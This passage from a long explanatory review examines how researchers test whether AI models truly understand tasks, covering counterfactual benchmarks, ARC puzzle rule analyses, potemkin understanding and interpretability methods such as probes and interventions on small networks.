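The researchers tested three vision–language models, which take images or video as well as text: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They used 27 clips, each with three ruler conditions and three wordings of the question, for a total of 243 questions per model. Neither Qwen model ever gave the correct spacing, and Gemini gave it once in 240 usable answers.

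A coincidence pushed these scores far below the 1/3 that a model could get without using the video. Gemini and Qwen3-VL almost always answered 1 mm, and Qwen2.5-VL answered either 0.5 or 1 mm, whatever spacing the ruler indicated. The marks were a sixteenth of an inch apart, or 1.5875 mm, and neither answer is within 10% of that spacing, half of it or double it. On a ruler with 1 mm marks, the same answers would have scored about a third. The researchers had themselves taken the marks for millimetres, and noticed the mistake only because the measured speeds differed from those of free fall by 40% on average. As a further check, they told each model to ignore the video and report two fixed values, one of them the ruler's true spacing. All three did so every time and scored exactly 1/3, far more than when they tried to measure.

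The reported speeds are more informative. Halving the ruler's scale multiplied Qwen2.5-VL's reports by 0.79 on average, whereas a perfect measurer's reports would halve. Doubling the scale multiplied them by 0.81. Rescaling the picture gave ratios of 0.91 and 0.81. These ratios are all fairly close to the constant solver's, which are all 1. But halving the ruler's scale implies q = 0.33 and doubling it implies q = −0.31, so no single exponent fits, and the model lies outside the family the theorem covers.

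That limitation is serious because the ratio depends on which items the tester chose, unless the solver follows a power law. For example, if a solver measures speed perfectly and then adds 1 metre per second, doubling the ruler's scale multiplies its report by 1.5 when the true speed is 1 metre per second and by 1.75 when it is 3. Qwen2.5-VL's response to the frame rate was even less consistent. Doubling the rate multiplied its reports by a mean of 4.6 but a median of 1.25.

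Qwen2.5-VL was tested with all three changes, but the other two models were not tested with a changed frame rate. The paper's abstract concludes that no model's answers could be distinguished from those it gave when told to ignore the video. This is too strong for Qwen3-VL, whose reported speeds rose by 59% on average when the picture size doubled. The paper acknowledges in its discussion that this rise rules out a purely constant solver. All the clips also come from one recording session of one kind of event. The experiment therefore supports only the more modest conclusion that these models did not reliably convert the ruler's scale into speed. The equations and the blind baseline do not depend on this result.

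### Asking deeper questions

Most tasks do not have inputs that a tester can multiply by two, but the tester can vary the questions instead. *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2024) defines five levels of understanding an algorithm by the questions a solver can answer about it. One of its two test cases is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides two others. The algorithm replaces the larger number with the remainder from dividing it by the smaller, and repeats until the remainder is 0. Starting from 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the GCD is 3, the last remainder before 0.

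| Level | What the solver must do | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the algorithm on easy inputs | What is the GCD of 24 and 15? |
| 2 | Show each step on harder ones | What is the GCD of 462 and 948, step by step? |
| 3 | State the whole procedure | Write code for the GCD of any two integers. |
| 4 | Find an input with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Which number below 55 takes the most steps when paired with 55? |
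| 5 | Reason about altered inputs or an altered algorithm | If x is larger than y, does replacing x with 2x always add divisions? |

The answer at level 4 is 34, which takes eight divisions. The answer at level 5 is no, because 3 and 2 take two divisions but 6 and 2 take only one. Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could pass the first three levels. A script and a solver with a more flexible grasp of the algorithm should perform differently on the last two.

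Students and three GPT models of the time answered such questions. The other test case was the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the greatest flow through a network of pipes by adding one path at a time. Among the 23 students whose answers counted, scores fell steadily from the first question to the fifth, and doctoral students did better than undergraduates on the last two. GPT-4 outscored the undergraduates on the last three questions and came close to the doctoral students, who were ahead on the fifth.

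Students and models with similar average scores did well on different tasks. Students did better at running the algorithm than at writing code for it, while the models did better at writing the code. When asked for a network in which Ford–Fulkerson needs exactly six paths, six of nine students described six parallel pipes and the other three left the question blank. None of the models' networks needed more than five paths. When asked to assess a true statement about GCDs, the models often tried to refute it. GPT-3.5 offered 8, 12 and 6 as a counterexample, even though both sides equal 2 for those numbers.

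Reid and Vempala conclude that GPT-4 has a functional but not fully robust understanding of both algorithms, and they caution that the small survey and the students' fatigue prevent a firm comparison with people. The levels rank questions by how hard the answers are to work out, so even a deep question separates reasoning from recall only if the model has not already seen the answer. Code for Euclid's algorithm is common in training data, which probably explains why level 3 was easier for the models than level 2. Textbooks also discuss the link between the algorithm's slowest cases and the Fibonacci numbers, which is one of the sample questions at level 5.

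### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

A tester can make recall less useful by keeping the task but changing a rule. In base 9, where 10 means nine, 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. Someone who understands column addition needs only to carry at nine instead of ten.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on counterfactual versions of 11 tasks. The models had to add in bases other than 10, run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. All four did substantially worse on the altered versions, and some arithmetic scores fell from near-perfect to near zero. On most tasks the models still did better than chance, and models that did well on the ordinary version tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues therefore place reasoning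 and reciting on a continuum.

Some questions in an altered task cannot separate the two solvers. The sum 12 + 34 is 46 in both base 9 and base 10 because nothing carries. Of the 5,184 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9, 1,260 involve no carry, so a solver that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would still get 24% right. If the tester left those sums out, that solver would get none right.

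The altered version of a task may simply be harder, and Wu and colleagues say they could not always match the difficulty. Base 11, for example, has an extra digit to handle. But all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Difficulty alone doesn't obviously explain why base 16 would be easier than base 11, but familiarity does. People would presumably also be slower in base 9. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could solve the problems with enough time, but they did not test this. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between the original and altered arithmetic tasks but did not close it.

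Later models had similar trouble with smaller changes. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) changed one condition in each of 158 school-level problems, and the scores of leading models often fell by more than 50%. Models that reasoned at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, did no better on the altered problems than models that did not.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed the facts in a text but kept the rules. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and produced ten fictitious versions of every text, with invented names and altered numbers and dates. Constraints kept each version coherent, so that the dead and injured still added up to the stated number of casualties. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models tested scored between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points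 lower on the fictitious versions. Over all the questions, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, so its error rate rose by 78%.

The wrong answers show whether this drop comes from solvers recalling stored facts instead of reading the text. Such a solver should give the real-world answer to a question about the fictitious version. Tighidet and colleagues found that such answers made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' errors on reasoning questions. Familiarity evidently helps in some other way, which they do not identify. Part of the drop in arithmetic could occur because the replacement numbers are more awkward to work with than the originals.

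The drop is much smaller than those of 2023 and 2025, but this does not show that newer models adapt better to new rules. Moving from base 10 to base 9 changes a step of the reasoning, and replacing Neil Armstrong with an invented astronaut leaves every step unchanged.

### Did the solver misread the question?

A solver can fail an altered task without lacking the ability under test. It may have misunderstood the instructions, failed to see the picture, or assumed that the tester made a typo.

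Wu and colleagues therefore paired each altered task with a much simpler question that also depends on the new rule. In base 9, they asked for the number after a given one, which requires knowing that 10 follows 8. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, which makes it less likely that the model misread the new rule. In one task, it had to write a program that drew an object upside down or on its side, with a line along the top edge of the picture. GPT-4 put the line where the rotation would take it, but sometimes left the object, such as a house or a penguin, upright.

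A model could understand the new condition but assume it was a typing error and that the tester meant the usual one. *Recitation over Reasoning* raises this possibility for its own problems. A different control, stating that the change is deliberate, makes this assumption less likely.

Khanbayov and colleagues supplied the ruler's scale as text to test whether the droplet models had merely failed to see the ruler. If that were the only problem, the models should then have responded like the perfect measurer, but none did. Qwen3-VL came closest, because its median report doubled when the stated scale doubled. However, its median report also rose by half when the picture changed size, although it should have stayed the same. Failure to see the ruler therefore doesn't fully explain the results. The models may have had trouble converting pixels into distances or handling the unusual combination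 of text and video. Separating these explanations would take another control that changes only the format.

It also helps to have a solver that passes the test. The agent that followed the pill across all four combinations of floor and side shows that the altered maze was solvable. In the droplet experiment, no model responded correctly to the ruler in any condition, so the experiment has not shown that a model that can measure would pass its test.

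### A procedure for testers

These experiments suggest a short procedure.

1. Name the rival solvers, including one that ignores the input and one that recalls stored answers. Passing the test will count only against the rivals on this list.
2. Work out what each rival would answer to each possible question, and keep the questions on which they differ most.
3. Compute the blind baseline for the questions that remain.
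4. Ask those questions, together with a simpler one to check that the solver has taken in the instructions.

For the two handwritten digits, the rivals might be the digit solver, the parity solver and a blind solver that does not look at the pictures. The digit solver and the parity solver tie when asked whether the sum is odd, and the parity solver can still average up to 60% when asked whether the sum is above nine. When asked for the sum itself, the parity solver can average at most 20%, by naming the most likely sum for the parities it sees, and the blind solver at most 10%, by always answering nine. A tester who draws pairs at random needs 28 questions about whether the sum is above nine to bring the parity solver's chance of a perfect score below one in a million, but only nine questions that ask for the sum.

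## Do models that solve abstract puzzles use the intended concepts?

A tester can easily list the rival solvers for adding two digits, but in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) the rivals are all the rules that fit a handful of examples. The engineer François Chollet published this collection of puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from very little experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids range from a single cell to 30 × 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

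In ARC, a solver must infer a rule from a few example pairs of grids. The examples alone never identify the rule, because infinitely many rules fit them. Chollet dealt with this by assuming that the solver shares basic human notions, such as objects, number and simple geometry, and prefers simple combinations of them. The intended rule is the one such a solver would choose. A correct answer shows only that the solver's rule agrees with the intended one on the test grid.

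### Where the scores stand

Models can now solve nearly all of the original puzzles, which are now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on them. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with interactive environments. People can solve all of the environments, but the best model scored below 1% when the foundation released them in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July.

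*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the model from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation uses the lower score, from its standard harness, to compare models. The other harness includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working text, so the 99.9% measures the model and those features together.

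### One row of colours, two rules

None of these scores shows which rules the models used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state a rule along with each answer. The models were o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before answering but are now well behind the best models. The 480 tasks came from ConceptARC, a simpler collection organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different".

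In one puzzle, each input is a row of coloured cells and the intended output is the colour in the middle. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4 stated a rule that begins "Find all values that appear with the minimum frequency in the input grid". The rule then sorts those values and returns the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. It fits all the examples and gave the right answer on the test grid.

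Three invented rows show where the two rules agree and where they don't.

| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 4 1 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 2 5 | 2 | 5 |

Claude's rule depends on the digits, which are arbitrary labels for the colours. If the designer had numbered the colours differently, the same cell would still be in the middle, but the second smallest value might belong to another colour.

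### How often the stated rules were the intended ones

Beger's team judged each rule as intended, unintended or incorrect. An unintended rule fits the examples but misses the intended concept, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples. When four team members separately judged the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

With text grids and the option to run Python code, o3 solved 75.6% of the tasks, Gemini 60.4% and Claude 55.0%. People in an earlier study solved 73%. The table shows the rules that accompanied correct answers.

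| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers therefore came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify almost a fifth of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%. That is unlikely, since 91% of the human rules the team could classify were intended, but the true gap may well be smaller than 20 points.

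The people also saw pictures, not digits. People given rows of digits might start sorting them too, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues accept the point but reply that it doesn't affect their main argument. Others had inferred that models reason with humanlike abstractions from their high scores on this same text format, and the rules the models stated show that this inference is unsafe.

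The rule a model states might also differ from the process that produced its answer. Beger's team checked whether each answer followed from its stated rule, and found that it did in more than 90% of tasks for every model. But a correct answer can fit more than one rule. When the middle colour is also the second smallest value, the answer fits both rules, so we can't tell from it which one the model used. A wrong answer that follows exactly from an odd rule is much better evidence that the model used that rule.

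Models also don't have one settled rule for each puzzle. The team gave each model the same 48 test grids three times, and the model's rule received the same judgement all three times in only about 55% of cases.

In a separate experiment that did not rely on stated rules, Beger and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle the same. Over two runs, the model's scores on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. Its scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were already much lower, also fell. They suggest that the model had become overfitted to the digits and may have used numerical patterns like Claude's. But the scores may also have fallen because grids of punctuation are harder for a model to read. Shuffling the digits among the colours would be a cleaner test, because it would break any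 rule that depends on numerical order while keeping the familiar format.

### Unintended rules fail more often

The counts below are a new calculation from the published percentages. They show how often each kind of rule led to a correct answer for text grids with Python available.

| Model | Solved with an intended rule | Solved with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
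| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |

All the rules in the right-hand column fit the examples, but about half of them or more gave the wrong answer on the next grid. Most of o3's 61 failures with unintended rules must have come from the rules themselves, since its answers departed from its stated rules in only about nine tasks altogether. Hard puzzles could prompt both strange rules and careless mistakes, but such mistakes might explain only a few of these failures.

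Some unintended rules succeed because the puzzle has few plausible answers. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, the answer appears to be a cyan line either along the top or down the right side. A solver that noticed only this could guess correctly about half the time, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a solver used the intended concept.

### When the rule is right and the answer is wrong

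When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of digits, the models often stated the intended rule and still failed. o3 stated it on 40.0% of tasks but solved only 29.2%, even with Python. Claude stated it on 14.4% and solved 6.9%, while Gemini stated it on 23.5% and solved 5.8%. The models often misread the grid's size, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Beger's team saw such visual errors in 49% of o3's tasks and 77% of Gemini's.

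Here the score underestimates competence, as in Garrido-Merchán and Blanco's example of a capable person who cannot get through an IQ test. The rule itself was also harder to find in pictures than in text, where o3 had stated the intended rule on 57% of tasks.

The official marking scheme understated Claude's competence in the text condition because it rejects answers in the wrong format. Without Python, Claude solved 60.2% of the tasks under that scheme, and 72.5% when the team accepted other formats, such as rows in brackets.

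### Ten test grids for each rule

Claude's rule for the middle colour passed because the test grid happened not to expose it. More test grids make such luck less likely. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with three example pairs and ten test grids. They reviewed all the puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

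The tests covered only models whose parameters are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right on average, but solved all ten grids for only 23.2% of the puzzles. If, for each puzzle, it had either found the right rule and applied it perfectly or failed on every grid, it would have fully solved about 63% of the puzzles. If its correct answers had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have fully solved about 1% (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). For 70% of the puzzles, the model solved some of the grids but not all.

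A model would produce this pattern if its rule were only partly right, or if it made mistakes in applying the right rule. Faulty puzzles are probably not the main cause, because between them the models solved all ten grids for at least 69% of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and worst on counting (33%), comparing objects (36%) and putting things in order (40%).

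Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network, VARC, from scratch on the example pairs alone. It fully solved 2% of the puzzles with three pairs per puzzle and 58.3% with 24. Extra pairs rule out wrong rules, but they also give the network more practice. Either way, some of these failures reflect how little three examples reveal, not only an inability to form the concept.

### Operations more than concepts

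The same researchers looked at how the networks grouped the puzzles internally. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state just after it read the third example, and averaged it over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. They measured how often a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same label than to that of a puzzle with a different label. Chance would give 50%.

In the network's early layers, puzzles grouped mainly by grid layout. In later layers, they grouped mainly by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. The figure for operations peaked at 73.4%, compared with 64.5% for the 16 concepts and 57.7% for the way the rule selects objects. When the researchers restricted the comparison to puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations fell only to 71.6%, so visual similarity doesn't explain much of the grouping by operation.

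In a puzzle that recolours whatever lies inside a box, "inside" belongs to the selection and "recolour" is the operation. The model scored slightly higher on concepts that mainly concern selection (66.0%) than on those that mainly concern operations (60.9%), so its scores do not support the idea that it represents operations better than selections, which the results on its internal structure might suggest. Mondorf and colleagues also stress that their analysis is correlational, and whether internal structure of this kind is better evidence than behaviour is a separate question.

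Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, tried to separate finding a rule from carrying it out. The VARC network stores a list of 512 numbers for each puzzle. They froze the rest of the network so that only this list could adapt to a new puzzle, and the network still solved 17% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. In a toy collection with 15 known rules, a simple classifier could identify the correct rule from the list every time.

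### Keystones and potemkins

Teachers face a version of the tester's problem when they set an exam, and a few questions are usually enough. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the limited number of ways in which people misunderstand a concept. For instance, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

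They define an interpretation f of a concept as a function that labels every relevant string, such as a poem or a definition, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and H is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions such that, for every f in H,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. Like Angluin's tell-tale subsets, a keystone set can rule out only the rivals on a particular list. If a model can misunderstand what a haiku is in a way no person would, it may pass every keystone question and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades known as Potemkin villages. They show that a keystone set is a valid test for models if models can hold exactly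 the same interpretations as people. It would be enough for every interpretation a model can hold to be one that people might hold.

Researchers looked for "potemkins", cases in which a model can define a concept correctly but can't use it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example, 40% at editing one, and about 27% at judging whether something was an example. (The published rate for judging is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 means chance.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that they did not.

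A correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, since a solver can recite one from a textbook. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore added correct judgements about examples to the keystone set, the answers taken as evidence of understanding, but this improved its predictions only modestly.

The researchers give examples of mistakes that a person with the concept would not make, but they did not test people on the same questions, so it is hard to know what people would have scored. Their definition also counts a single error as a misunderstanding, because an interpretation gives one fixed answer to each question. People who understand a concept can still make slips, as when a poet who understands sonnets miscounts a syllable.

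Another of their tests suggests that models vary a good deal in this respect. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so in fewer than 2%. However, o3-mini was still inconsistent in another test, in which the models wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. Its grades were wrong by its own standards about a third of the time.

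### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, brought this approach back to ARC and applied it to newer models. After seeing the examples for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a model had to do five things:

- write a program for the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair;
- repair a pair that breaks the rule;
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

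The table compares ordinary ARC scores with the share of puzzles on which a model succeeded at all five uses. The last column gives the share expected if success at each use were independent of the others.

| Model | Ordinary ARC answer | All five uses | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
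| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The ordinary score can mislead. Kimi solves far fewer puzzles than Claude by that score, but about as many when a puzzle counts only if the model passes all five uses. Much of the drop from the ordinary score to the five-use score is to be expected, however, because any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will pass five tests less often than one. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets.

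Beger and colleagues tried to separate this unreliability from a narrow grasp of the rule. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and compared testing all five uses once with testing a single use five times. Testing the five different uses exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and repeating a single use did so in 20.2%. Almost all of this difference comes from the task of inventing a pair. Without that task, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%, so the experiment gives little evidence that testing different uses exposes more failures than repeating one.

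The researchers also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another question was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. A low figure is expected here, because a right program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. How often the models erred when their program was right is more informative. Across the five models, the published counts give error rates of 7% for judgements about pairs, 16% for invented pairs and 10% for backward inferences. These are real inconsistencies, but the models used the rule correctly in most cases.

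The results were much worse on 50 new puzzles the team made by hand. Ordinary scores ranged from 17% to 64%, and no model succeeded at all five uses on more than 8% of the puzzles. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this, since several of the models probably trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but the new puzzles may also be harder. The team confirmed that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way, but did not measure how often people succeed at all five uses. The models also mostly ran on low reasoning settings. Finally, a pair that the test counts as wrong may follow a different rule that fits the examples equally well.

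### Is an unintended rule another kind of understanding?

A more basic objection to all this work is that a solver whose rule fits the evidence and gives the right answers may understand the puzzle in its own way, and denying this could be chauvinism, as with Block's Martians. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf make a similar charge against tests of language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2026). One error they describe is overlooking side demands of a test that stop a competent model from performing well. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's way of solving a task only because people would solve it differently.

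The ConceptARC study by Beger and colleagues partly avoids the first error, since it shows that pictures and answer formats can hide a rule that a model has found. Beger and colleagues also describe unintended rules as mismatches with the concepts people use, not as mistakes. Comparing a model's rules with human concepts is right for a benchmark meant to measure humanlike reasoning, but a solver with an unintended rule doesn't necessarily understand less.

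One of the team's own examples shows how hard it can be to tell intended rules from unintended ones. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini gave a rule that removes a magenta cell if it touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The team judged this unintended because it uses connections between neighbouring cells as a stand-in for containment. But an unbroken path to the edge is close to what "outside" means. A better reason to fault the rule is that, if the aim is to remove everything outside a shape, it would leave the middle cell of a solid 3 × 3 magenta block, which touches no black cell.

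Each unintended rule should therefore be judged by the answers it gives on other grids. A model whose strange rule keeps giving the intended answers has a functional understanding of the puzzle, and calling it anything less would be chauvinism. But this defence covers only some of the rules in the ConceptARC study, since o3's unintended rules led to the right answer just 55% of the time. If the examples also allowed the rules that failed, o3 didn't reason badly, but it still didn't find the rule that the puzzle's designer had in mind.

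The potemkin results are less open to the charge of bias. Mancoridis and colleagues appeal to how people behave to explain why exams work, but lines that don't rhyme fail to fit an ABAB scheme whether a person or a model wrote them. Human scores would still matter for deciding how many such failures a solver could make and still understand the concept.

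## Would looking inside the solver settle it?

Two solvers that give the same answer to every possible question, as the two-state and ten-state parity machines do, can differ only in their internals. Most rival solvers would disagree on some question, but a tester may never think of it. Both cases give a reason to look inside the solver. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) makes the theoretical point that different internal mechanisms in causal models can agree on the result of every experiment that alters only observable quantities.

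Anyone who has a neural network's files can easily record every number it computes and change any of them, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything a behavioural test could find.

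The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from 15 pictures at a time. The researchers made the second by starting with the same layout and random weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons), then training it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull.

Every neuron also has a value for every pixel, so its activity can be displayed as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the other network, the pictures are a patchwork that becomes symmetric only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind a unified factored representation, in which the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call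 the second a fractured entangled representation, in which the network stores the same regularity in several disconnected pieces, and features that should be independent interfere with one another.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the second network, changing a weight distorts the skull and almost always breaks its symmetry. They picked which examples to display but published all of them. Changing many weights at once in random directions gave similar results.

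The detailed comparison covers only three pictures, and its extension to language models is an analogy backed mostly by behavioural evidence. GPT-3, for example, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. GPT-4 gets such questions right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 might have a single way of counting or just more pieces that cover more cases, and correct answers alone don't show which.

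### Adding on a clock face

The skull networks differ in how tidily they do the job. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports networks that use different algorithms for the same task, addition modulo 59. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock.

Networks trained on this task usually arrange the numbers in a circle, a pattern that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways of using the circle:

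- The clock algorithm adds angles. On a twelve-hour dial, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The total is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.
- The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the point is in.

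The table shows this calculation for five pairs that add up to 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The halfway points of these pairs all lie on the line from 1 to 7.

| Pair | Direction of the halfway point | Distance from the centre (rim = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Towards 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | Towards 1 | 0.87 |
| 6 and 8 | Towards 7 | 0.87 |
| 3 and 11 | Towards 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 10 | None | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the pizza algorithm. The numbers 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre. The halfway point of 5 and 11 is also the centre, but they add up to 4 instead of 2. The networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers limited one pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

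A network gives every candidate answer c a score and picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores from one circle are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Unless a and b are opposite each other on the circle, both algorithms give their highest score when c is the correct sum. A tester who sees only the answers therefore can't tell the algorithms apart, but one who sees the scores can, because the pizza algorithm's scores shrink as a and b move apart on the circle. Testers can sometimes distinguish algorithms without looking inside the solver if they record more of its output.

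Researchers now dispute whether the two networks use different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined one pizza network and one clock network that Zhong's team had trained. They grouped the neurons that share a circle and found nearly identical pizza-like discs in the first layer of both networks. They found the same in hundreds of newly trained networks, and conclude that the clock algorithm does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one abstract method in both pizza and clock networks, in which each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals and several groups together single out the answer.

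Zhong and colleagues mainly compared the final scores and how those scores respond to changes in each input, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the shape of the activity in groups of neurons. So whether two very small networks run "the same algorithm" depends partly on the level of description, even with full access to both.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers have two main ways to find out what a network's activity represents. The first is to train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict some feature from the activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that feature, but the network may not use it. A picture of a 7 contains everything needed to recognise a 7, so a powerful enough probe might identify all ten digits from the early layers of a parity solver.

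The second method is intervention, which changes the network's internal activity and checks the effect. Suppose a network is given pictures of a 7 and a 4, and a researcher overwrites its state for the first picture with the state it would have for a 5. The odd-or-even answer should stay the same in both the digit solver and the parity solver. But in the digit solver, the later state that represents the sum should change from 11 to 9, whereas the parity solver has no such state.

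Representational understanding also requires the states to guide the answers, and a probe can't show whether they do. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence than a successful probe.

In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) describe a case where probing could not show which algorithm a network used. They trained 100 small networks to turn x into 2x + 2. A network could double x and then add 2, or add 1 and then double. A probe recovered both possible intermediate values, 2x and x + 1, perfectly from every layer, because each is a simple function of the other. Intervening on the intermediate value might not help either. If the network passes on a single number, raising x + 1 by 1 is the same change as raising 2x by 2, and the output would rise by 2 under either algorithm.

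The researchers therefore measured how quickly each network learned new formulas. A network that doubles first needs one change to compute 4x + 2 but two to compute 4x + 4. The reverse is true for a network that adds first, because 4x + 4 is 4(x + 1). They used six such pairs of formulas and classified a network only if at least five indicated the same order. By this standard, 54 networks added first, 13 doubled first and 33 remained unclassified. If the result for each pair had been random, only about 22 of the 100 networks would have been classified.

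However, learning speed may not reveal the algorithm. Morrison and colleagues also built a tiny network by hand whose parts plainly double first. Their method gave that result under one learning rule and the opposite result under another, so it measures the network together with how it learns.

### Boards and sums

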